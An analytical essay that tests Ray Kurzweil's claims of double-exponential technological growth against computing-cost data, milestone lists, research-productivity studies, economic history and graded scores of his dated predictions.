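*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives a different picture of the same history. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, collected data on 253 ways of calculating, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. He set the speed of a person working by hand at 1, which is roughly the speed of someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

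No single test works for both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus had to link several. Linking them could have produced a large error over a trillionfold improvement. As a check, a colleague had a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. On this simple arithmetic, the Dell was about 470 billion times as powerful as a person, close to the 410 billion from the linked tests.

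The table shows how long the cost of computing took to halve, calculated from the rates Nordhaus estimated for each period.

| Period | Time for the cost of computing to halve |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | No clear fall in cost |
| 1945–1955 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 38 months |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months |

These times got longer for forty years after the war and then suddenly fell, whereas double-exponential growth would have shortened them steadily. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but the accelerations in 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear. Nordhaus's best estimate for the first break was 1944, although he couldn't distinguish it from neighbouring years. He also couldn't explain why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

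Kurzweil could reply that his theory predicts a jump whenever a new paradigm takes over, and that the acceleration is visible only over the long run. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because his five paradigms have only four transitions between them.

How smooth the curve looks also depends on prewar machines, for which the data are poor. Moravec's thousandfold improvement by 1940 would mean calculators were already improving quickly. Nordhaus found that even the best prewar machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He had performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but thought the price and performance figures were reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three. On Nordhaus's estimates, electronic computers started a period of rapid growth where there had been very little,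 whereas on Moravec's they sped up growth that was already under way.

Estimates of how fast computing got cheaper differ even for recent decades. From 1969 to 2005, the cost of computing halved about every 16 months by Nordhaus's measure, but US government price indexes for computers implied a halving time of three to four years. One reason is that computers do more than calculate. In late 2005, Dell sold a computer for $809 whose processor cost $218. The rest paid for things like the hard drive, case and software, whose prices probably fell more slowly.

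### Did chips improve exponentially at all?

A few years before Nordhaus's study, the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that even plain exponential growth was a myth. In the 2002 article *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi checked the popular claim that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 18 months. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every 18 months would have raised that to about 1.5 billion by 2000, but the Pentium 4 had 42 million. Doubling every two years, the rate Moore gave in 1975, would have led to about 52 million, which is much closer to the actual count.

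Transistor counts grew unevenly between those dates. They doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after Intel introduced its 80386 chips, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. They rose sharply when Intel began putting more memory on the same chip as the processor. One version of its Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors, and another released a couple of months later had 19 million.

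Tuomi also looked at quality-adjusted computer prices. In the estimates he used, desktop computers got 18 percent cheaper each year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent from 1989 to 1994, and 41 percent from 1994 to 1999. He calculated that prices had halved every 50, 28 and 24 months in those periods, always more slowly than the commonly cited 18 months.

But Tuomi mistakenly gave the doubling times of something that rises by 18, 34 or 41 percent a year. A price that falls by those percentages halves in about 42, 20 and 16 months. So by the late 1990s, computers were getting cheaper slightly faster than popularly claimed, and the decline in prices had sped up, as Kurzweil would expect. The estimates are uncertain, though. Tuomi cites another study in which prices fell only 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, halving about every 45 months.

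Kurzweil responded by comparing two computers he had used. One, at MIT in 1967, ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars. The other, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran a billion per second. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi was right, these machines never existed. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that progress was linear.

Tuomi hadn't claimed that. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Rieber (2014) attributes the argument between Tuomi and Kurzweil to two meanings of "exponential". Tuomi meant growth at a constant rate, while Kurzweil used the word much more loosely. Kurzweil's two computers show an improvement of at least four-millionfold over about 36 years, or one doubling every 20 months on average. But a plain exponential, a double exponential or a series of irregular jumps could all start at the first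 computer and end at the second, so the comparison can't show which occurred.

### What happened next

The double exponential and the hyperbola both predict that doubling times will keep shrinking. For several important kinds of hardware, the opposite happened.

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, stopped growing exponentially in about 2004 because faster chips were producing too much heat. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used a 2002 industry forecast to project clock speeds up to 2016, but actual growth was far slower. The number of transistors kept rising exponentially because manufacturers put several processors on each chip. The extra processors help most with work that can be divided among them.

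Growth in memory capacity slowed too. The capacity of DRAM chips, a computer's main working memory, doubled every 18 months for two decades. After 1998 it doubled every two years, and the next doubling after 2006 took four years. Hard drives had been getting cheaper exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, and by 2014 they still hadn't resumed their earlier fall. The floods are weak evidence about the limits of the technology, but a smooth curve fitted to past data doesn't account for such disasters.

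Rieber found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially in 2014, and suggested that heat might soon slow this growth too. Epoch AI later examined 470 models of graphics processor (the type of chip companies use most for AI) released between 2006 and 2021. Performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, compared with the little over one year that Nordhaus had found for computers from 1995 to 2006. The two studies measured different machines in different ways, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks, but there is no sign of the doubling time of about a year that Kurzweil's formula predicts for 2006 to 2021.

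Kurzweil's latest book reports an 11,200-fold improvement since 2005, which also counts against his formula. The formula predicts roughly a 200,000-fold improvement by 2023, and even a plain exponential, with no acceleration after 2005, predicts about 55,000-fold. Unless his books measure very different machines, both predictions were too high, the formula's by a factor of about 18.

Kurzweil's 11,200-fold increase is still much faster growth than Epoch AI estimates for graphics processors. One reason may be that many AI chips now do less precise arithmetic. A chip can perform more calculations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, and neural networks can often tolerate the loss of precision. But designers can't keep reducing precision for long, because halving 8 bits three times leaves only one.

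Since 2011, storage and the cost of computing have followed a piecewise exponential more closely than either accelerating curve. This is only a modest success, because the version that Nagy and colleagues fitted had one break, when growth sped up, and did not predict the later slowdown. A second break would account for the slowdown, but a curve can fit almost any data if we add a break whenever growth changes pace.

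### Cheaper computing or more money?

The computing power available to AI companies has grown much faster than the computing power a dollar buys, because the companies also spend much more. Kurzweil's chart of computing power per $1,000 leaves out this growth in spending.

A 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, published by Epoch AI, separates the two. It covers 500 AI supercomputers (large clusters of chips used to train and run AI) from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months, while the cost of their hardware doubled every year. Performance therefore doubled one and a third times a year, and higher spending accounted for one of those doublings. The remaining third came from better performance per dollar, which doubled only about every three years.

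A nine-month doubling time is short by historical standards. Nordhaus reports that the performance of the world's fastest supercomputer grew by 87 percent a year between 1993 and 2006, doubling about every 13 months. Someone looking only at total computing power could conclude that Kurzweil's acceleration had continued.

The official list of supercomputers shows no such acceleration. In November 2011 the fastest machine on it, Japan's K computer, did 10.5 quadrillion calculations per second. In November 2024 the fastest was El Capitan in California, with 1.74 quintillion. That is a 166-fold increase in thirteen years, or doubling about every 21 months. AI companies don't have to submit their systems, so the list may miss some of the biggest, but the machines governments build for science are clearly improving more slowly than they used to.

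In Kurzweil's theory, rising spending makes computers' performance per dollar improve at an ever faster rate. In AI supercomputers, the extra spending has mostly gone toward buying more chips. If spending on the leading systems stopped rising and performance per dollar kept improving at the same pace, their computing power would double every three years instead of every nine months.

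## Does the claim hold for technology and science as a whole?

Kurzweil began with microchips and then extended the law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang, so that it covers the first chemical structures, life, brains and all human technology (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). The historian Henry Adams proposed a similar "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how fast coal production was doubling. He later applied it to human thought, and expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

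Technology as a whole has no unit of measurement like calculations per second for computers. People have mostly tested the wider claim using lists of historical milestones, the amount of research it takes to make progress, and the size of the economy.

### Why lists of milestones seem to speed up

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis showed how long ago each event happened, and the other showed the time until the next event. Both axes were logarithmic, and the points lay close to a straight line. Early events were hundreds of millions of years apart, and recent ones only decades.

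People know far more about recent history than about the distant past, and this alone could produce such a line. Suppose important events have always happened at a steady rate, but a historian lists one from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so events seem to come ten times faster at each step. A historian making the same kind of list in 1500 would have found events crowding together toward 1500.

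In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2025) recalls being told that he should have counted Facebook as a milestone because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether people would have heard of either in a thousand years. Modis thinks he can mostly avoid this bias toward recent events by using only the most important milestones, because people are unlikely to have forgotten any of those since the Renaissance. That is reasonable for the last 500 years, but Kurzweil's trend line goes back billions of years.

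Kurzweil answered by combining fifteen lists, including ones from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, which all show the same acceleration. But he took them from Modis's articles, and Modis (2006) explained in *The Singularity Myth* that they were not fifteen independent sources. One consisted of Modis's own guesses. Another came without dates, so Modis added them himself. The fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period and came with dates.

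Even in fifteen independent lists, the errors wouldn't cancel out. Their authors all lived at about the same time and knew much more about the recent past, so they would err in the same direction.

### The same milestones on an S-curve

Modis thinks the milestones follow an S-curve. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, grouped 302 dates from 13 lists into 28 milestones. He assumed that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds, multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are equally important, the complexity that each one adds is

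ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the importance and ΔT is the number of years until the next milestone. A milestone that leads to another after 50 years therefore adds twice as much complexity as one that leads to another after 100. This isn't really a measurement of complexity, since it only turns the gaps between dates upside down.

The way Modis grouped the dates also built in some acceleration. He sorted them into periods that got longer going back in time, and chose the periods so that each contained one cluster of dates. The gaps between his milestones were therefore likely to shrink towards the present.

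Modis then fitted an S-curve and an exponential to the results, and reported confidence levels of 70 percent for the S-curve and 30 percent for the exponential. Each level is how often random error would produce a mismatch at least as large if that curve were right, not the chance that the curve is right. A level of 30 percent is much too high to rule out the exponential. The S-curve fit better, but the curves differ mainly in the last few milestones. For each milestone in the last hundred years, Modis had only one date, so he filled in an average for the error. In 2006 he wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously". *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that his data could be either the first half of an S-curve or the run-up to a singularity.

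The forecasts are a better test. After the Internet in 1995, the exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the S-curve predicted the next one in about 2033. In a 2020 update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis said that none of the exponential's three milestones had appeared. He now counts AI as a milestone that arrived in 2023, ten years before his S-curve predicted, so both curves were wrong, though the S-curve was closer.

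But Modis also decided what counted as a milestone. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses 14, starting with the domestication of fire. The table shows the last six.

| Milestone | Date | Years until the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 1513 | 287 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars, planes | 1903 | 46 |
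| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | – |

The latest gap is the shortest, but Modis thinks we are near the peak because the gaps have been shrinking more slowly. From fire to the industrial revolution, each gap was on average about 40 percent as long as the one before. At that rate, the last three gaps would have been about 41, 16 and 7 years.

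Adding one event can change this picture. If Modis had counted the Moon landing in 1969, the gaps since 1949 would be 20, 26 and 28 years, and progress would seem to have been slowing for decades. If he had counted the iPhone in 2007 instead, the gaps would be 46, 12 and 16 years, and progress would seem to have sped up sharply after 1995. His forecast that the next milestone will arrive in about 2050 is therefore very uncertain.

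Modis also makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on milestones: no growth in nature is exponential forever, so every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil agrees that there are limits but thinks they are very far away. Modis tried to estimate how far by looking at world population, American oil production and Moore's law. In each case, he judged that the total grew less than a hundredfold after its growth started to look explosive. But as he shows in the same article, an exponential can seem to turn explosive at almost any point, depending on the scale of the graph. He also assumed in 2006 that the number of transistors on a chip had at most about five doublings left. At one doubling every two years, those would have run out in about 2016, but transistor counts kept rising.

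### The wrong kind of acceleration

Even if all the dates are right, the milestone charts show hyperbolic growth, not double-exponential growth. If each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the one before, all the remaining gaps add up to a finite time. On Modis's exponential fit from 2002, every future milestone would arrive within 26 years. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* also describes the Kurzweil–Modis list as hyperbolic, but Kurzweil rejects hyperbolic growth.

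Critics can make the same mistake in reverse. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, argues that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if we take it literally. Kurzweil thought the twentieth century's achievements would take 20 years at the pace of 2000. Bess says the process would double again in 14 years, then in seven, "and so on". If each period were half as long as the last, progress would become infinite by about 2028.

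Kurzweil's rule is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the first 20 years' worth of progress, measured at the starting rate, takes about 12.5 years, and the next three equal amounts take about 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These periods shrink more and more slowly, and their total grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

Fisher and Severini think disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly about how people interpret history, rather than about the technology. That seems right for milestone lists, since reasonable people can choose different events and nobody can prove them wrong. But researchers can measure whether discoveries are getting harder to make.

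### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that science tends to slow itself down, an effect they call the complexity brake. In their article "The Singularity Isn't Near", excerpted in *Existential risk from AI*, they say that as researchers learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to go further. Their example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is the brain, where scientists find more variation between neurons the closer they look. Allen and Greaves also say that major breakthroughs come at irregular times, which makes them hard to fit to a smooth curve.

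Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book. He mainly argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves thought, because the genome doesn't contain enough information. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concern the brain. That is less than many computer programs contain. He argued that the brain gets its enormous number of connections by repeating patterns and by learning.

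This limits how much information the brain's design starts with, but we can't infer from it how long it will take to understand the brain. A short set of instructions can produce something very complicated, and a developed brain also contains what its owner has learned.

AI has since made a lot of progress without relying on advances in neuroscience. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the argument allowed three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. The basic idea for neural networks came from the brain, but developers have mostly improved them by the third route. So Allen and Greaves may have been right that neuroscience gets harder but wrong about how much this would slow AI.

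In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet says progress is roughly linear in AI and in every other field he knows. He thinks people who see exponential progress usually rely on figures such as the number of patents, which reflect how many people work in a field, not how fast it advances. To test this, we need to measure research separately from its results.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth in transistor counts on computer chips with the number of researchers it required, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Transistor counts grew about 35 percent a year throughout, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. If each researcher in 2014 had been as productive as in 1971, transistor counts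 would have been doubling about every six weeks.

Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and the US economy as a whole. American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity was growing no faster. This economy-wide result matters most here because it includes new fields as well as old ones. It therefore addresses Kurzweil's possible reply that single technologies always run into diminishing returns and new paradigms then replace them.

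### What diminishing returns do to a double exponential

In Kurzweil's model, people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to N × W, where W is the knowledge they already have and N is the money they spend. N can also stand for the number of researchers. To allow for discoveries getting harder, we can replace W with W^φ:

dW/dt = c × N × W^φ

Here c is a constant, and φ (phi) describes how much existing knowledge helps people make new discoveries. Kurzweil assumes φ is 1. If discoveries get harder to make, φ is below 1.

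Dividing both sides by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, G:

G = c × N × W^(φ − 1)

Now suppose that N rises as e^(gt), so research effort grows at a constant rate, g. Then G changes at the proportional rate

(dG/dt) / G = g − (1 − φ) × G

The first term, g, raises the growth rate because more people are doing research. The second term lowers it because discoveries are getting harder, and this effect gets stronger as knowledge grows faster. The two balance when

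G = g / (1 − φ)

If φ is below 1, the growth rate always moves towards this value, from above or below. Knowledge then settles into plain exponential growth, even though research effort is still rising exponentially. If φ is exactly 1, the second term disappears and the growth rate rises forever, which gives a double exponential.

Bloom and his colleagues report that research effort on chips grew about 6.8 percent a year while transistor counts grew about 35 percent. If growth had settled at its long-run rate, 1 − φ is about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8, which is fairly close to the constant returns that Kurzweil assumed. But even at φ = 0.8, chip companies have to increase their research by 6.8 percent a year to keep transistor counts growing at 35 percent. The paper's estimates for the US economy as a whole put φ at about −2, which means discoveries get harder much faster than they do for chips.

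When G is far below its limit, the formula's second term is small, so the growth rate rises almost exponentially and knowledge follows nearly a double exponential for a while. Then the growth rate levels off. So even if the growth of computing power sped up throughout the twentieth century, as Kurzweil claims, that wouldn't show that returns were constant.

This result depends on research effort growing at a steady rate. If that effort stopped growing, the growth rate of knowledge would fall towards zero. If AI systems did much of the research, N would rise along with W, and growth could keep accelerating even with φ below 1.

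### Is the economy accelerating?

A reader commenting on *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* suspected that technology without Moore's law and its consequences would look nothing like an exponential. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Another comment pointed out that the economy as a whole does grow exponentially, though its growth rate would have to keep rising for the growth to be double-exponential.

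William Nordhaus, who did the study of computing costs since the nineteenth century, looked for signs of this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He argued that cheap computing can sharply accelerate growth across the whole economy only if it can replace other goods, services and workers. If people still need housing, food and care that computers can't provide, those slower-growing sectors will take up an increasing share of their spending and hold back overall growth. If companies can't replace workers with machines and software, a shortage of workers will limit how much they produce.

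Nordhaus therefore tested whether spending was moving towards information products, whether productivity growth was rising, and whether capital, especially computers and software, was becoming more important compared with labour. He concluded that the singularity was not near. Most of the tests showed no sign of it, and productivity growth wasn't rising. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both growing, but so slowly that any takeoff would be about a century away.

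His data came from before the recent growth in AI, so the results could change. But Todd still saw no large effect on GDP in 2026.

David Roodman looked at a much longer period in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. He fitted a model to estimates of the world's total output since 10,000 BCE, allowing for random shocks and for growth that slowed, stayed constant or sped up. The best fit was hyperbolic, with a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite. Roodman didn't think this could literally happen, but he took it as a sign that the world economy may be unstable and could collapse as well as explode.

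In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, objected to the ancient data. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE, so researchers usually estimate it for periods like this by making a rough guess at the population and assuming that most people earned barely enough to live on. If they also assume smooth growth between a few dates, a curve fitted to the results will look smooth because of that assumption.

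Garfinkel found no reliable evidence that growth sped up steadily between the invention of farming and the industrial revolution. He thought the history fitted at least as well with a few separate jumps, including one when people began farming and another when they industrialised. Like the piecewise exponential for computing hardware, this account gives no way to predict when the next jump will come. But it doesn't imply that output will become infinite in 2047 or any other year.

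A similar forecast has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues reported in *Science* that world population had followed a hyperbola for about two thousand years. They calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. In early 2026 the population was a little over eight billion. Its growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, a few years after they published.

World economic growth has also slowed, from more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in recent decades. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis says US GDP growth is no longer even exponential. He suspects that slower population growth reduces innovation about 25 years later, when the children who were not born would have started their careers. The timing is speculative, but the formula for diminishing returns gives the general idea some support. Fewer people eventually means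 fewer new researchers, which lowers g and therefore the long-run growth rate.

Kurzweil argues that GDP leaves out much of what people gain from information technology, since a phone can now do the work of many expensive machines and a lot of software is free. GDP probably undercounts these benefits, but if it had always missed the same share, measured growth would still have sped up whenever real growth did. To hide a double exponential, the missed share would have to grow every decade, and quickly enough to make a rising growth rate look like a falling one.

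## How did Kurzweil's own dated predictions turn out?

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made hundreds of separate predictions about life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He thinks that about nine in ten of his predictions for 2009 came true or nearly did. Volunteers who graded the same chapter found that fewer than half did, and the 2019 chapter did much worse.

### From 94 percent to 24

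| Graded by | Year predicted | Statements | Right or nearly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, late 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

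IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that Kurzweil first scored his predictions in reply to a blogger who had listed seven that seemed wrong. He called 89 of 108 "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) later divided the chapter into 147 predictions and discussed each one. He counted 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong.

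John Rennie, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, objected to how Kurzweil interpreted his own words. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" by 2009, and he graded this correct. Rennie called them a niche product and cited a market forecast that even in 2015 they would make up only about 25 percent of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest. Kurzweil also defended a prediction about displays in eyeglasses by saying that some existed and that he hadn't said they would be common. Rennie found it hard to reconcile these defences with Kurzweil's complaint that his critics read him too literally.

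Rennie also thought some of the successes were less original than they looked. Admirers often credit Kurzweil with predicting in 1990 that ordinary people would shop and talk online. But by 1987 the French were already looking up phone numbers and chatting with strangers on almost three million Minitel terminals, which the government gave away to telephone subscribers.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the study with the misread column, recruited volunteers online to grade the predictions. Eighteen signed up, and nine gave 531 verdicts in total on a five-point scale from true to false. They graded the statements in random order, so they couldn't pick the ones they had opinions about. He told them to read vague words as someone in 1999 would have, and to give no benefit of the doubt. But his rules also gave Kurzweil two extra years and didn't penalise trivial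 predictions. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, could choose which statements to grade and was harsher.

These volunteers came from places where people like to discuss the future, so they were probably not hostile to Kurzweil. They may have missed some obscure products, as one reader suggested. But most of the difference probably comes from predictions that used words like "common", which Kurzweil often counted as correct if the technology was on sale. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very bad at assessing himself.

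In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 3,078 verdicts. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the breakdown: 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. The volunteers' top-rated prediction was that the underclass would still be an issue. They unanimously rejected five statements, all about virtual reality, including one that phone calls would have three-dimensional images so convincing that you couldn't tell whether the other person was in the room. Counting these five misses separately makes the record look worse, because they all come from one mistaken expectation, just as counting several consequences of Moore's law as separate hits makes it look better.

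### Four predictions in detail

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would create "the majority of text" by speaking to a computer. He graded this partially correct, but he marked an almost identical prediction in his passage on education as wrong. He added that it might plausibly come true within ten years, but in 2026 people still type most of what they write. A *New York Times* reviewer reported 99.5 percent accuracy for one dictation program in 2006, so accuracy doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Typing is quiet, and many people find it easier to compose and correct text at a keyboard.

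**Portable computers.** Kurzweil also predicted that people would primarily use portable computers. He graded this correct because laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. Sales don't measure use, since many people still had older desktops, but smartphones have since made the prediction plainly true. In the same passage he predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He graded that correct too, citing clip-on music players and a jacket with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. IEEE Spectrum accepted the claim about portable computers but questioned this one. Devices clipped to clothes or carried in pockets aren't embedded in clothing. Smart watches and rings are now common, but computers in clothing are still rare.

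Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would do about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. He graded this correct because graphics cards costing about $500 could do between half a trillion and two trillion. The cards reach that speed only on work that can be split into many parallel parts, but AI is that kind of work, so his grade seems fair.

He predicted that in 2019, about $6,000 ($4,000 in 1999 dollars) would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and performed 11 trillion, and concludes that he was off by a factor of about 1,000. Graphics cards were better value, and by that measure he was off by a factor of about 300, if $1,000 bought a trillion calculations per second in 2009 and this doubled every two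 and a half years, as Epoch AI found for graphics processors. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a desktop machine for about $4,000 that could do a million billion calculations per second, but only in 4-bit arithmetic, and this is still well short of his target.

Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would be "over one hundred" by 2019 and about 120 by 2029. The 2019 prediction was clearly wrong, since life expectancy in the United States was just under 77 in 1999 and about 79 in both 2019 and 2024. His prediction that bioengineered treatments would have "reduced the toll" from cancer and heart disease by 2009 is harder to judge. He graded it correct because death rates had fallen, but he gave much of the credit to better imaging and to drugs, only some of which were early examples of bioengineering.

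### How many were just late?

Kurzweil often defends a miss by saying the prediction was only a few years early. Armstrong's gradings don't separate predictions that came true late from other misses, but the table does so for ten of the best-known misses.

| Prediction | Due | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer doing 20 million billion calculations per second | 2009 | Arrived in 2012 |
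| Three-dimensional chips in common use | 2009 | Arrived in the 2010s, in flash memory |
| Telephone translation in common use | 2009 | Arrived around 2020, on smartphones |
| Synthetic voices that sound fully human | 2009 | Arrived in the 2020s |
| Most text created by speaking | 2009 | Possible, but most people prefer typing |
| Continued economic expansion | 2009 | Wrong: the year brought a deep recession |
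| A brain's computing power for $4,000 | 2019 | Not yet |
| Chips made mostly of carbon nanotubes | 2019 | Not yet |
| Fully convincing virtual touch | 2019 | Not yet |
| Life expectancy over one hundred | 2019 | Not yet |

Four of the ten predictions, all for 2009, came true late. Another four, all for 2019, still haven't come true. The other two were wrong about something other than timing. One was about what people would choose to do. The other, which The New Atlantis picked out from a critical review in *Forbes*, was that the advance of computers would keep the economy growing and make prices fall outside the computer industry too. These ten aren't a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of his predictions.

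Some readers of the 2020 grading wondered whether Kurzweil's predictions were right but his dates too early. His predictions for 2019 should then come true by 2029 if everything arrives ten years late, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he thought. Neither rule works for life expectancy, which would have to rise by more than twenty years between now and 2039.

How late a prediction comes true depends on how fast the technology is improving. In 2009 the fastest supercomputer was about ten times too slow for Kurzweil's target, but supercomputers were doubling in speed about every year, so the delay was three years. He also predicted that a $4,000 computer would match the human brain's computing power by 2019. Computers at that price were then about 300 times too slow, or about eight doublings short. At two and a half years per doubling, they would reach his target around 2040.

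### Do the hits support a double exponential?

Kurzweil's prediction that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations per second was one of his best for 2009, because it had a number and a date and didn't depend on how people would behave. In an earlier book he had predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. His predictions about what people would do with computers, such as dictating most text, were less accurate. Two of his failed predictions for 2019, that most meetings and most teaching would be remote, briefly came true in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been available for years, but most people hadn't wanted to use it that way.

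One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil*, however, thought Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and had done much better on software. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019, which was bold because most AI researchers had lost interest in them. He was right about that, but wrong to expect the same of genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating evolution.

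Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that the computing power a dollar buys had followed a "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential" curve for 110 years. His successful 2009 prediction can't show that the growth was doubly exponential, because over a single decade his accelerating curve and simple annual doubling differ by less than a factor of two. The graphics cards he cited as proof differed from each other by a factor of four.

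The prediction for 2019 was a better test. Computing power per dollar had to rise 5,000-fold between his 2009 and 2019 figures, doubling about every ten months. At Epoch AI's rate, it rose about 16-fold. Even the sixteen-month doubling time in Kurzweil's 2024 book gives only about 180-fold. The miss is therefore evidence against annual doubling as well as a double exponential. The growth that did occur could have been a plain exponential with a longer doubling time.

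The book's next hardware prediction is that $1,000 will buy the computing power of a thousand human brains in 2029. To get there from the actual level in 2019, computing power per dollar would have to double every six months throughout the 2020s.

### Where does the 2029 date stand?

Kurzweil's predicted date for human-level AI was early by the standards of 1999, but others had made similar predictions. In 1993 the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In 1998 Moravec predicted that cheap computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s.

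Most AI researchers expected a longer wait than Kurzweil did. He cites a poll at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, in which he says the most popular answers for when a computer would pass the Turing test were 25 and 50 years away. Müller and Bostrom report much more skeptical answers from the same conference to the question of when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41 percent said it would never happen. That is a harder target than the Turing test, but it is closer to what Kurzweil expects by 2029.

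Since then, other people's dates have moved towards his. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' date for machines that can do every task was 32 years later than his in 2016, but 13 years later by the end of 2024. Kurzweil kept his date in his 2024 book. It once looked extreme, but some serious forecasts are now earlier. Kokotajlo's group, for example, expects AI to take over AI research before 2029.

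That is more impressive than most of his correct predictions about gadgets, but it does little to support his method, because hardware has fallen far behind his schedule, AI companies have made up the difference by spending more, and nobody has copied a human brain. If AI does reach human level in 2029, Kurzweil will have predicted the year correctly despite being wrong about much of how it happened.

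Kurzweil also made an interim prediction that by 2019 there would be "prevalent reports" of computers passing the Turing test, though not in rigorous tests. This was at least partly right, since many newspapers reported in 2014 that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy had passed after fooling a third of its judges. GPT-4.5 did far better in 2025, but in five-minute conversations, whereas Kurzweil's 2002 bet of $20,000 with Mitch Kapor requires two-hour interviews.

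In a film Kurzweil made, an AI character named Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He says his vision would then be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries, not by four years. But the bet makes no allowance for a near miss, so Kapor would win.

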